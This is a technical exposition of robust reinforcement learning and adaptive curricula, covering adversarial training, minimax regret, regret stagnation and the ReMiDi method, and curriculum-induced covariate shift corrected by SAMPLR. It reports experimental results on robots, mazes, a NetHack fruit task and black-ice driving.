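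An adversary that chooses independently in each state has more freedom than one whose choices in different states depend on one another, so the worst case looks worse. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the ordinary policy's worst-case return is 31.51 against the independent adversary and 35.63 against the dependent one. A policy optimised against the independent adversary has a worst-case return of 38.69 against it.

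Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach to neural networks and simulated robots. Their adversary pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, with forces up to a fixed limit. The idea is that many modelling errors act like extra forces, as when higher friction than expected resembles a push against the direction of motion. Training alternates between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent.

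They trained 50 policies per task and also tested them without an adversary. Training with the adversary raised the best policy's return from 5093 to 5444 on a two-legged running robot (HalfCheetah) and from 5418 to 5854 on a walking one (Walker2d). The best return fell slightly on the hopper, from 3614 to 3590, and on a swimming robot, from 358 to 354. The policies also performed better when mass and friction changed. Ordinary training already aims to maximise return on the undisturbed task, so the two gains must mean that it had stopped short of the best policy and that the adversary helped find a better one.

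Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task. Dennis and colleagues later demonstrated this on a hopping robot. Their adversary applied torques to the robot's joints, with a limit that rose from a tenth of the robot's strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations. Against a return-minimising adversary at full strength, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

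### Performance without the disturbance

Small disturbances can still substantially reduce an agent's return. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with training against an adversary that slightly falsifies a simulated robot's observations. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

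| Robot | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Worst attack, ordinary training | Worst attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 79 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 336 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | −213 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | −3107 | 1648 |

Adversarial training lowered the undisturbed return by 32% to 72%. In the theory that Li and colleagues use, the permitted falsifications never change the best action, so the same policy is optimal with and without an attack. They therefore attribute the drop to training. The strongest adversary creates many points where the return is low but the gradient vanishes, and the agent gets stuck at one of them. If some falsifications in the experiments did change the best action, part of the drop would instead come from a conflict between maximising return under attack and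 maximising it without one.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, report a case with no such loss. They trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, with 20 runs per method, and measured cost, so lower scores are better. Without a disturbance, ordinary training scored 0.61 and the method of Pinto and colleagues scored 0.59. However, training with the adversary gave little protection. Under a constant push stronger than any in training, the two methods scored 28.76 and 28.48. Two other methods, which let the adversary interfere with the controller's actions, did much worse without a disturbance, scoring 4.24 when the adversary replaced a tenth of the actions and 8.17 when it contributed a tenth of every action.

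The results were different for a harder task with two linked poles. Lee and Lee used an adversary that maximises the total cost divided by the total squared force, so a stronger push raises this ratio only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. The undisturbed cost fell to 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost with ordinary training. The method of Pinto and colleagues, with the same limit on force, had a cost at least 13 times as high. Random pushes also improved on ordinary training, though by less. With a single pole, the ratio method's undisturbed cost was 1.91, but its difference from the best method was not statistically significant.

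### Which limits on the adversary matter

The most important limit keeps a good return possible whatever the adversary does. Treat each permitted disturbance as a level, and let Δ be the gap between the best possible return on the richest level and the best possible return m on the poorest. A minimax regret policy earns at least m − V everywhere. A maximin policy has the highest possible minimum, so it must earn at least as much. Its regret is therefore at most (m + Δ) − (m − V), and since the cost in average return cannot exceed the largest regret,

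$$\text{cost in average return of a maximin policy} \le V + \Delta.$$

With unsolvable mazes, Δ is close to 1, which is nearly the whole range of returns, so the bound allows almost any loss. If the agent can largely compensate for every disturbance, Δ is small and maximin is nearly as safe as minimax regret. As with minimax regret, the bound applies only if the intended distribution includes only levels the designer allowed.

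A small Δ does not ensure that training finds the policy. In the theory of Li and colleagues, V and Δ are both zero, yet their agents lost up to 72% of their return. To address this, they adjust the adversary's strength during training, and they report better returns with and without an attack. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) instead adjusts the weight on robustness, raising it when the worst-case return falls below a target and lowering it otherwise. The two-pole experiment also suggests that a cap on force may not be enough if the adversary benefits from pushing as hard as the cap allows.

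Choosing the cap requires knowing how much disturbance the agent can withstand, which is hard to know before training. On the hopper, Dennis and colleagues gave the PAIRED adversary the same rising torque limit as the return-minimising adversary. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible even at full strength, because torques that made the task impossible would have given it no reward.

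## Levels on which the agent cannot improve

A regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing unsolvable levels, but it can keep choosing solvable ones where the agent lacks the information to do better. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Their example adds the pair of indistinguishable T-shaped mazes to a set of ordinary ones. The goal is in the left arm of one T-maze and the right arm of the other. Reaching it earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. In the ordinary mazes, which the agent can tell apart from the T-mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

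### Why training stays on the T-mazes

Suppose the agent turns left with probability q in a T-maze. If the goal is on the left, its expected return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 2(1 − q). If the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. The two regrets add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q = 1/2. Regret in an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9. The minimax regret value V is therefore 1.0, and all of it is irreducible.

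An ideal adversary always picks the level with the highest regret, so it picks a T-maze at every stage of training, however badly the agent does in the ordinary mazes. At equilibrium the adversary uses the two T-mazes equally often, because otherwise the agent could raise its average return by always turning towards the more common goal. The agent can then learn nothing more from its training levels, though it may be unable to solve any ordinary maze.

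Any policy that chooses each arm of the T-mazes with equal probability has a largest regret of 1.0, whatever it does elsewhere. One such policy solves every ordinary maze, while another walks into the nearest wall until time runs out. Minimax regret ranks them equally, so choosing the better one would raise average return without increasing the largest regret.

If the agent will be used only in ordinary mazes, the second policy loses the entire attainable return of 0.9. This is within the general bound on the loss in average return, but only because V is so large. Without the T-mazes, V would be zero as long as one policy can solve all the ordinary mazes. Adding two levels that never occur in use therefore removes the guarantee that the agent solves the ordinary mazes. The success theorem of Dennis and colleagues does not restore this guarantee, because no policy reliably succeeds in both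 T-mazes.

A smaller irreducible regret does less harm. With rewards of 0.3 and −0.3 in the T-mazes, V would be 0.3. The adversary would choose ordinary mazes as long as the agent's regret in any of them was above 0.3, so the agent would have to reach the goal in at least two thirds of its attempts at each maze before training could stall.

### Experiments built to show the problem

Beukman and colleagues compared ordinary minimax regret training with their method, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), in four settings. They deliberately included levels with high irreducible regret in all four. Earlier methods could only estimate regret, but they scored levels by exact regret except in the robot experiments, where they had to approximate the best possible return.

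The simplest setting has six levels, two actions and episodes that last one step. When every level had its own observation, ordinary training reached zero regret on all six. The researchers then grouped the levels into three pairs and gave both levels in a pair the same observation. In the first pair, the correct action earns 1 and the wrong one −1, and the two levels have opposite correct actions, as in the T-mazes. Each of the other two pairs combines a level with rewards of 0.7 and −0.7 and a level with rewards of 0.1 and −0.1, again with opposite correct actions. The agent can limit its regret on such a pair to 0.175 by choosing the action that suits the 0.7 level seven times out of eight. But it only has to choose this action 29% of the time to keep its regret within V, which is 1. In 50 runs, the ordinary adversary soon sampled only the first pair, and the agent's regret on the others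 stayed above the attainable minimum. ReMiDi reached the minimum on all three pairs.

In the second setting, each newly generated level was equally likely to be a T-maze or an ordinary maze with 25 randomly placed walls. The researchers ran robust prioritised level replay with exact regret, computed from the shortest path to the goal. This method ended up training almost exclusively on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on a standard set of unfamiliar mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes only at first, and its agents solved more of the test mazes. ReMiDi's agents also outperformed agents trained against a return-minimising adversary.

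A variant of this experiment replaced the T-mazes with ordinary mazes in which the agent was blindfolded, so its observations contained only zeros. Level replay again trained almost entirely on the levels with irreducible regret, but its agents still solved many of the test mazes, although ReMiDi's agents solved more. Finding a goal blindfolded seems to teach an agent more about mazes than turning left or right at random does. An agent that trains mostly on levels with irreducible regret can therefore lose only part of its performance elsewhere, if what it learns on them is useful on other levels.

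The third setting is a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. On half of the generated levels, the agent sees which lever is correct, and earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest, the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. The agent can only guess on these hidden levels, which returns −9.69 on average. The best possible return is 10, so the irreducible regret is 19.69. Regret on a level with a visible answer cannot exceed 2, so an agent could always pull a wrong lever on those levels and still satisfy minimax regret.

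Both methods solved about 1 in 64 of the levels with hidden answers, as expected from guessing. On the levels with visible answers, ReMiDi's agents were always right, while those trained by level replay failed because they had almost never trained on such levels. If an agent were meant to be used only on levels with visible answers, guessing would lose it 1.97 of the 2 points between the best and worst returns. The tie would still be possible if hidden and visible answers earned equal rewards, because an agent that ignored the visible answers would then have a regret of 1.97, equal to V, on both kinds of level.

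The last setting uses four simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator. On type A levels, the robot must walk forward while the level scales its actions up or down. On type B levels, it must choose the sign of one component of its action with no clue to which sign is correct, and it gains 10,000 points if right and loses 10,000 if wrong. The robot can see which type of level it is on. Guessing on type B levels leaves an irreducible regret of 10,000, while a good walk earns only a few hundred points. The table shows average returns for walking with no disturbance, with standard deviations over ten runs.

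| Robot | Robust level replay | Return-minimising adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 ± 2 | −49 ± 4 | 257 ± 35 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 ± 14 | −16 ± 3 | 321 ± 16 |
| Hopper | 67 ± 19 | 86 ± 15 | 193 ± 2 |
| Walker | 126 ± 68 | 148 ± 67 | 344 ± 21 |

The best policy for undisturbed walking must achieve an average return at least as high as ReMiDi's. If the robots are meant to walk undisturbed, level replay therefore falls short of the best possible average return by at least 307 points for Ant, 340 for Half-Cheetah, 126 for Hopper and 218 for Walker.

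These experiments confirm that stagnation occurs when the irreducible regret is large enough, but they do not compare ReMiDi with domain randomisation. Half of the randomly generated mazes were ordinary, so an agent trained on random levels would have spent about half of its episodes in those and might have avoided most of the loss without any new method.

### Solving the game in rounds

ReMiDi aims for a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It keeps the worst-case guarantee and adds further requirements for levels that the first adversary ignores:

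1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game, and note which levels the adversary uses at equilibrium.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour after every history that its policy can produce on those levels.
3. Remove those levels from the adversary's options and solve the game again. The agent can change its behaviour only after the remaining histories.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have between them used every level.

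If π is the policy from the earlier rounds and Θ′ is the set of levels used so far, the agent must choose a policy of the form

$$\pi'(a\mid\tau) = \begin{cases}\pi(a\mid\tau) & \text{if following } \pi \text{ on some level in } \Theta' \text{ can produce } \tau,\\ \bar\pi(a\mid\tau) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where τ is the agent's history, a is its next action and $\bar\pi$ is any policy. In the maze example, the first round fixes an even guess in the T-mazes. The second adversary can choose only ordinary mazes, which look different, so the agent is free to learn how to solve them.

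The refinement theorem of Beukman and colleagues makes three claims about this procedure. The policy after each round is still a minimax regret policy. Its regret on levels from earlier rounds does not change. And on the levels that no earlier adversary has used, written $\Theta\setminus\Theta'_i$ for round i, the largest regret does not rise:

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'_i}\text{Regret}(\pi_i,\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'_i}\text{Regret}(\pi_{i-1},\theta).$$

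On earlier levels the agent behaves exactly as before, so its return is unchanged. On the other levels it could keep its previous policy, so the best policy available to it cannot have a higher worst-case regret. Since regret was at most V on every level after the first round, it stays at most V on every level.

Refinement can also tighten the bound on the loss in average return. Let V₂ be the largest regret on the remaining levels after the second round. If the intended distribution contains none of the levels from the first round, this loss is at most V₂, by the same argument that gave the bound V. In the maze example, the bound falls from 1.0 to zero.

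### Why earlier behaviour has to stay fixed

Beukman and colleagues show with a small example that applying minimax regret afresh after every history, using only the levels that are still possible, can destroy the original guarantee. An agent is on level A or level B and receives a signal that is right 99% of the time. It then has to bet 100 dollars on which level it is on. If it follows the signal, it wins 98 dollars on average on either level. The best possible average is 100 dollars, so its regret is 2 dollars.

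After the signal, both levels are still possible. An agent that now applied minimax regret from scratch would ignore how likely the signal makes each level and toss a coin to guard against both. It would then win nothing on average, and its regret in the original game would be 100. The refined procedure avoids this because the first round determines what the agent does after either signal, and later rounds cannot change it.

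Because the agent's behaviour on levels from earlier rounds is fixed, it must act the same way on any remaining level that begins identically, until it can tell the two apart. A policy without this restriction might have lower worst-case regret on the remaining levels. Beukman and colleagues suggest as future work a rule that breaks ties by the second-worst level, then the third-worst, and so on, whether or not the agent can distinguish those levels from the earlier ones.

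The later rounds still minimise worst-case regret, which need not raise average return. Suppose the car from the icy road example sometimes comes to a fork where one branch earns 20 and the other loses 20. It can see the fork but not which branch is correct, so V is 20. Always driving fast on ordinary roads has a regret of 14 on ice, which is below V, so it is now compatible with minimax regret. Its average return on ordinary roads is 9.0 when 5% of them are icy. The second round would replace it with the mixture that drives fast two times in nine, which lowers the largest regret on ordinary roads from 14 to 3.11 but also lowers the average return there to 6.59. A designer who knew how often roads were icy could instead choose among the minimax regret policies by average return.

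Beukman and colleagues prove that, after any history it can produce, the refined policy acts optimally for some beliefs about which level the agent is on, and that it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule where possible. In the proof, the initial beliefs are the level frequencies of the first adversary that can lead to that history. Those frequencies can differ greatly from how often the levels occur in use, so the word "Bayesian" in the objective's name does not mean that the agent uses the intended distribution.

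### From the theorem to a working method

The theorem assumes a finite level space and an exact equilibrium in every round. The procedure could need as many rounds as there are levels, and training isn't guaranteed to converge in even one of them. In practice, ReMiDi runs for a fixed number of rounds, four in the mazes and two in the lever and robot experiments, and ends each round after a set amount of training.

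Each round uses robust prioritised level replay with a new buffer. When the agent plays a candidate level, ReMiDi repeats the agent's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the whole episode matches one on an earlier level, ReMiDi rejects the candidate. If only the beginning matches, ReMiDi can store the level, but it updates the policy only on the part that differs. This comparison matters for the T-mazes because their random borders made every stored level different, although they all played identically.

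ReMiDi trains a single network, although the theory uses a separate policy for each round, and it does not train on earlier buffers again. Updates on new levels can therefore change behaviour that the theorem assumes is fixed, so the worst-case guarantee holds only approximately for a trained agent. The researchers suggest occasionally training on the old buffers to reduce forgetting.

ReMiDi also needs a way to determine which histories a level can produce. It could do this exactly in its tests because all the environments were deterministic. For environments with chance events, Beukman and colleagues propose making the random seed part of the level, or learning a model that estimates how likely a history was under earlier adversaries. Adding the seed could increase irreducible regret, because the best policy for each level would then be tailored to the outcomes of all its chance events,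 which the agent can't predict. The agent might therefore have high regret merely because it was unlucky.

### Simpler remedies

An adversary can also leave the T-mazes if it gets a bonus for spreading its choices, as in the method of Monette and colleagues. Without further limits on its choices, an adversary with a bonus of weight α would choose a level with regret s with probability proportional to $e^{s/\alpha}$. Suppose α is 0.1 and the buffer is half T-mazes with a regret of 1.0 and half ordinary mazes. The ordinary mazes then make up 27% of training when their regret is 0.9, but less than 1% once it falls to 0.5. The bonus breaks the tie in principle, because the agent now gains from lower regret on any level. But progress slows long before the agent masters the ordinary mazes, and a larger bonus moves training closer to uniform sampling. Beukman and colleagues expect such a bonus,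 or a slower adversary, to help without removing the underlying inefficiency.

Another option is to replace regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the level. This would help in the lever game, where an agent that guesses the hidden answer succeeds with probability 1/64, so learnability is only 0.015. In a T-maze, however, guessing succeeds half the time, so learnability is at its maximum even though the agent cannot improve. SAMPLR, which corrects for distorted frequencies of hidden conditions, is also unreliable here because it assumes that the adversary still samples every level that occurs in use.

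### Signs of stagnation in other benchmarks

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly, they say, because a single policy can often do well on all levels. Results from Monette and colleagues fit this explanation. In mazes without added T-mazes or blindfolds, their method with exact regret outperformed every other method they tested when each agent was evaluated on the solvable levels where it performed worst. They describe stagnation as a drawback of regret but did not include ReMiDi in their comparison.

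The other reason is that most methods use imperfect estimates of regret, so they may not settle on the levels where true regret is highest. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that in a robot navigation task the usual estimates tracked the agent's success rate more than its regret. But these errors don't reliably steer a method away from levels on which the agent cannot improve. One common estimate is the highest return the agent has had on a level minus the return it expects. In a T-maze, this settles at 1 once the agent has guessed right and learned to expect an average return of 0. An ordinary maze that the agent has never solved scores about 0, so the estimate can favour T-mazes even more strongly than true regret does.

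Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, using an environment that was not designed to show stagnation. They trained agents in Kinetix, a benchmark of randomly generated physics tasks, for two billion steps with five runs per method. In the largest Kinetix configuration, prioritised level replay kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability. They compare this with regret stagnation but do not claim to show that the regret was irreducible.

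Experiments by Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest another possible cause. As training went on, the network's weights grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its predictions of return became worse at ranking outcomes. The priority score depends on errors in those predictions, so a high score may partly reflect a poor prediction rather than a level on which the agent can improve much. When the researchers limited the size of the weights and changed how the network learned to predict returns, agents solved more levels and earned higher returns under the same rule for choosing levels, so at least some of the lost performance was recoverable. Removing high-priority levels as if their regret were irreducible could have deprived the agent of levels it could still learn.

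## Training that distorts how common hidden conditions are

An agent that must guess a hidden condition should base its guess on how often that condition occurs. If training selects levels by regret, the condition may be more or less common in training than in use. The agent can then learn the wrong guess, even if it trains on every kind of level. Jiang and colleagues call this change in frequency curriculum-induced covariate shift. A covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model trains on and those it receives later, and the curriculum is the sequence of training levels.

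### Visible and hidden parts of a level

Suppose the agent's history τ reveals one part of the level, v, and leaves another part, h, uncertain. For example, v could be the layout of some rooms and h could be which of two fruits in the last room earns a reward. If P gives the training frequencies, the probability of a hidden condition given the history is

$$P(h\mid\tau)=\frac{P(v)\,P(h\mid v)\,P(\tau\mid v,h)}{\sum_{h'}P(v)\,P(h'\mid v)\,P(\tau\mid v,h')}=\frac{P(h\mid v)\,P(\tau\mid v,h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid v)\,P(\tau\mid v,h')}.$$

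The frequency of the visible layout, P(v), appears in every term and cancels, so it doesn't affect the probabilities of the hidden conditions. Those probabilities are the weights in the agent's expected return from that point on. Training more often on some layouts therefore leaves the best action after any history unchanged, as long as every layout still occurs. If P(v) falls to zero, the agent never trains on that layout and may do anything there. Changing P(h | v) does change the weights, and a large enough change can make a different action best.

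This result is about the best policy. A real network can also lose performance when visible features shift, as *DRED* (2024) found in the video game Miner.

Training needs to match the frequency of h given v, not just the overall frequency of h. Suppose the apple is the correct fruit in 70% of levels, whatever the layout. A replay buffer could match that rate overall even if the apple is correct in most of its short levels and the banana in most of its long ones. The agent would then learn to choose a fruit by the length of the level, although length doesn't predict the correct fruit in deployment.

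Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, study a stronger version of this problem in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Pushing the box onto the goal gives a reward of 10 or −10, depending on a hidden variable that is unfavourable three times in four. The box is yellow when the reward would be 10 and blue when it would be −10, so the agent should wait for yellow. If the curriculum fixes the colour to yellow, the hidden variable still varies, but the agent can no longer infer it from the colour. A push then returns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average, and the agent learns never to push.

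The researchers tested prioritised level replay and three other curriculum generators five times each. None of the agents learned the task while the generators could change the colour. When the researchers excluded those changes, the agents learned it and did better than agents trained directly on the original task. So a curriculum can safely change a visible feature only if the feature keeps its usual relationship to what the agent cannot see.

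### Apple or banana

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task built on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent passes through up to eight rooms and eats either an apple or a banana in the last one. Each level has one correct fruit, which the agent cannot identify. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. The agent has 250 steps, and it must kick locked doors until they open and avoid hurting itself by kicking the walls.

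If the apple is correct with probability q, always eating it returns 3q on average and always eating the banana returns 10(1 − q). The apple is better only when q is above 10/13, or about 77%. In the main experiment q was 70%, so the best policy is to always eat the banana, which returns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple.

The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps, with ten runs per method. Domain randomisation used the correct frequencies, but its agents struggled with the rooms and their average return levelled off at about 1.0. Robust prioritised level replay did worse. Neither method taught the agent to eat the banana consistently.

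The conflict between minimax regret and average return is far too small to explain this result. An agent that eats the banana with probability b has a regret of 3b on apple levels and 10(1 − b) on banana levels. These are equal at b = 10/13, which gives a largest regret of about 2.31. Ignoring discounting and assuming that the agent always reaches the fruit, this ideal minimax regret policy would average

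$$0.7\times3\times\tfrac{3}{13}+0.3\times10\times\tfrac{10}{13}\approx2.79,$$

only 0.21 less than the best policy.

The same calculation at other frequencies gives further evidence against this explanation:

| How often the apple is correct | Best average | Average of the minimax regret policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.00 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.19 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 7.00 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

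Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with q at 50% and 30% and found that level replay did less harm the further q was below 77%. If the agents had reached the minimax regret policy, the harm would have grown instead.

The more likely cause is that training never settled. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels, so level replay selects apple levels more often. Once they make up more than 77% of training, the apple becomes the better choice. An agent that switches to it has a regret of 10 on banana levels, so level replay starts selecting those more often instead. If the true share of apple levels is 70%, a rise of seven percentage points is enough to start the cycle, but if it is 30%, the rise must be 47 points. The recorded training levels did show large, rapid swings in the share of apples. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point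 out that such shifts add to the changes in experience that any agent causes as its policy improves.

### Resampling the hidden condition

The simplest remedy is to let the curriculum choose only the visible part of each level and to resample the hidden part at its true rate. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In the fruit task, level replay still selected the rooms, but the apple was correct 70% of the time. These agents learned to solve levels with more rooms than the other agents could, and they always chose the banana when they solved a level. Ordinary level replay also selects rooms, so the comparison suggests that swings in fruit frequency caused much of its weaker performance.

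Naive grounding also changes what counts as regret, because the adversary can no longer pick an apple level. It can only pick a layout in which the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always eating the banana achieves the best possible average there, 3.0, so the choice of fruit adds nothing to the minimax regret value V, and the conflict over it disappears.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim propose a causal rule that leads to the same remedy in this task. Under their rule, a curriculum may change a variable only if, given what the agent observes and does, the change has no further effect on later rewards. The curriculum may therefore change the layout but not the correct fruit. Applying the rule requires a diagram of which variables affect which, but no numerical frequencies, provided the simulator already draws the hidden variables at their true rates.

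Naive grounding does little harm when the hidden condition affects only the final reward, because an agent that practises on more apple levels learns nothing extra about opening doors. Ice on a road, however, changes what happens throughout the episode, and an agent that rarely drives on it gets little practice at recovering from a skid.

### SAMPLR

Jiang and colleagues designed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) to let an agent practise on unusually icy roads without learning that ice is common. The curriculum determines which situations the agent gets into, and the true frequencies determine what happens next. In their driving task, training works as follows:

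1. Level replay selects a track, complete with its ice, and the agent drives on it in the main simulator.
2. Before each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state. It keeps the track's shape but redraws the ice on all tiles that the car has not yet visited.
3. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state.
4. The agent learns from this fictitious transition rather than from the real one. The score that decides whether to replay the track also uses the fictitious transitions.

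The redrawn ice has to fit what has already happened in the episode. Each track has its own ice rate q, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, and every tile is icy with probability q. The average rate is 1/16, or about 6%. After the car has crossed $N_+$ icy tiles and $N_-$ dry ones, Bayes' rule gives the distribution

$$q\mid\tau\sim\text{Beta}(1+N_+,\;15+N_-).$$

If four of the first ten tiles are icy, the expected rate of ice on the rest of the track rises to 5/26, or about 19%. Redrawing the ice on those remaining tiles at 6% would be wrong, because a road that has been icy so far is likely to stay icy.

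Jiang describes SAMPLR as an adaptation of off-belief learning, a method for training agents to cooperate. Off-belief learning trains an agent as if its partners had so far followed a fixed policy, such as acting at random, so the agents cannot develop private codes. In SAMPLR, the level selector takes the place of the partner, and the agent learns as if the selector had picked hidden conditions at their true rates. Jiang argues that the same correction can be added to nearly all automatic curricula.

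In the fruit task, SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding, because the hidden condition affects only the last reward.

### Driving on black ice

The driving agent sees the track from above but cannot see the ice. An icy tile has no friction, so the car cannot accelerate or brake on it. The agent earns 1000 points for completing the track, split equally among its tiles, and loses 0.1 points per step. Jiang and colleagues trained it for five million steps on random curved tracks and tested it on models of Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex. The table gives average returns with standard errors over ten runs.

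| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomisation | Robust level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended distribution (6% on average) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

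On the intended distribution of ice, level replay scored 75 points (12%) less than naive grounding. The difference is about 3.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both methods selected tracks by estimated regret and made the same number of policy updates, so the main difference between them is how they treated ice. The 38-point gap between level replay and domain randomisation is much less certain, because it is only 1.2 times its standard error and domain randomisation made twice as many updates in the same number of steps.

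Level replay had the lowest average return at every ice rate, even on very icy tracks, where a car that had become over-cautious from training on too much ice should do well. Its agent had met less ice in training than agents trained with domain randomisation or naive grounding. Jiang and colleagues suggest that level replay favoured ice-free tracks because regret grows with the size of the returns, which are higher on those tracks. They had expected level replay to do worst but had not predicted whether its policy would be too cautious or too bold.

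The derivation above shows only that a shift in hidden conditions can change the best action, so it doesn't determine the direction either. In this experiment, selecting levels by estimated regret lowered average return without protecting against rare conditions. The estimate came from errors in the agent's predictions of return, so an adversary with exact regret might have selected a different amount of ice.

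SAMPLR exposed the agent to more ice than any other method and still matched naive grounding on the intended distribution. Its advantage is at high ice rates, which are so rare that they barely affect the average. Under the Beta(1, 15) distribution, only 3.5% of tracks have an ice rate above 20%, and about one in 2,100 has a rate above 40%. A training run took 42 hours with SAMPLR and about 24 with each of the other methods.

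Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvements are statistically significant, with p < 0.001 at ice rates of 40% and 60% and p < 0.05 at 80%. The standard errors in the table suggest weaker evidence in some comparisons. SAMPLR's lead over domain randomisation is about 2.4 times its standard error at 40% ice and 1.5 times at 80%.

The experiment also departs from the theory because SAMPLR redraws the ice according to everything that has happened in the episode, but the driving network that Jiang and colleagues describe has no memory. The network must respond to the same image in the same way whether the road so far has been icy or dry, so its response is a compromise between the two. Training on more icy histories can therefore still influence that compromise, even if every fictitious transition follows the true odds. The average of 616 suggests that this did little harm here.

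### The robustness theorem

Let $\bar U(\pi\mid\tau)$ be the expected return from history τ onwards when hidden conditions follow their true frequencies. SAMPLR maximises the average of $\bar U$ over the histories that arise in training. A policy that can respond to each history separately need not sacrifice return on one to gain it on another, so the exact optimum is the best response to every history that training covers, however often each occurred.

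Real training finds only an approximate optimum, so a small shortfall on average could conceal a large one in rare situations. A policy within 1 point of the best average can still fall 100 points short on 1% of levels. Jiang and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. Let $D_\theta^\pi$ be the distribution of histories that policy π produces on level θ, and let

$$\bar U_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_\theta^\pi}\left[\bar U(\pi\mid\tau)\right].$$

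A policy $\bar\pi$ is robustly ε-Bayes-optimal if $\bar U_\theta(\bar\pi)\ge\bar U_\theta(\pi')-\varepsilon$ for every possible level θ and every other policy π′. Their theorem states that SAMPLR produces such a policy, π\*, if training brings π\* within ε of the optimum on the histories it produces on the levels where its regret is highest. The proof compares π\* with the best policy under the true frequencies, $\bar\pi^*$, and writes $\hat D$ for that distribution of histories:

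$$\bar U_\theta(\bar\pi^*)-\bar U_\theta(\pi^*)\;\le\;\bar U_{\hat D}(\bar\pi^*)-\bar U_{\hat D}(\pi^*)\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

The second inequality is the assumption that π\* is nearly optimal on those histories. The first inequality holds only if "regret" means how far the agent falls short of the best policy that also has to guess the hidden condition. The theorem can fail under the ordinary definition of regret, which compares the agent with a policy tailored to the level.

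For example, suppose an agent in the fruit task can see the layout from the start and always eats the banana. It reaches the banana every time in one-room levels but only 80% of the time in eight-room levels. Its ordinary regret is close to 3 on one-room apple levels, slightly lower on eight-room apple levels because of discounting, and about 2 on eight-room banana levels. The adversary therefore selects one-room apple levels, where no agent that had to guess the fruit could do better than always eating the banana. The agent meets the theorem's condition with ε = 0, yet it averages about 2.4 in eight-room levels when about 3.0 is possible. This is another case of regret stagnation. SAMPLR scores levels on fictitious transitions, which redraw the fruit, so its scores should be closer to the definition the proof needs.

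The proof also has to hold the histories fixed. By definition, a policy's value on a level depends on the histories it produces, but $\hat D$ contains only those that π\* produces. If both policies start from the histories of π\*, and regret has the required meaning, the first inequality follows because no level's shortfall can exceed the maximum. The theorem then guarantees that π\* is nearly optimal from the situations it reaches, on both common and rare levels. Jiang's thesis gives the same proof without these qualifications.

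Even in this form, the theorem only rules out decisions that are poor given what the agent knows, so the return can still be very low in the less favourable hidden condition. For example, if the agent always reaches the fruit, always eating the banana is robustly Bayes-optimal with ε = 0, but it earns nothing on the 70% of levels where the apple is correct.

### Conditions for the remedies

The analysis assumes that every level that occurs in use still has some chance of appearing in training. SAMPLR can correct what happens after a history only if that history arises in training. In the driving task, the buffer held only 500 tracks at a time, so the agent also had to generalise from those to other tracks.

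SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any state in the middle of an episode. Jiang and colleagues note that most simulators allow this or need only simple changes. Where it isn't possible, they suggest learning a model of the environment. A learned model would introduce errors, which their experiments avoided by using a second copy of the simulator. The experiments also read the number of icy tiles directly from the simulator, whereas a learned model would have to infer it from how the car moved.

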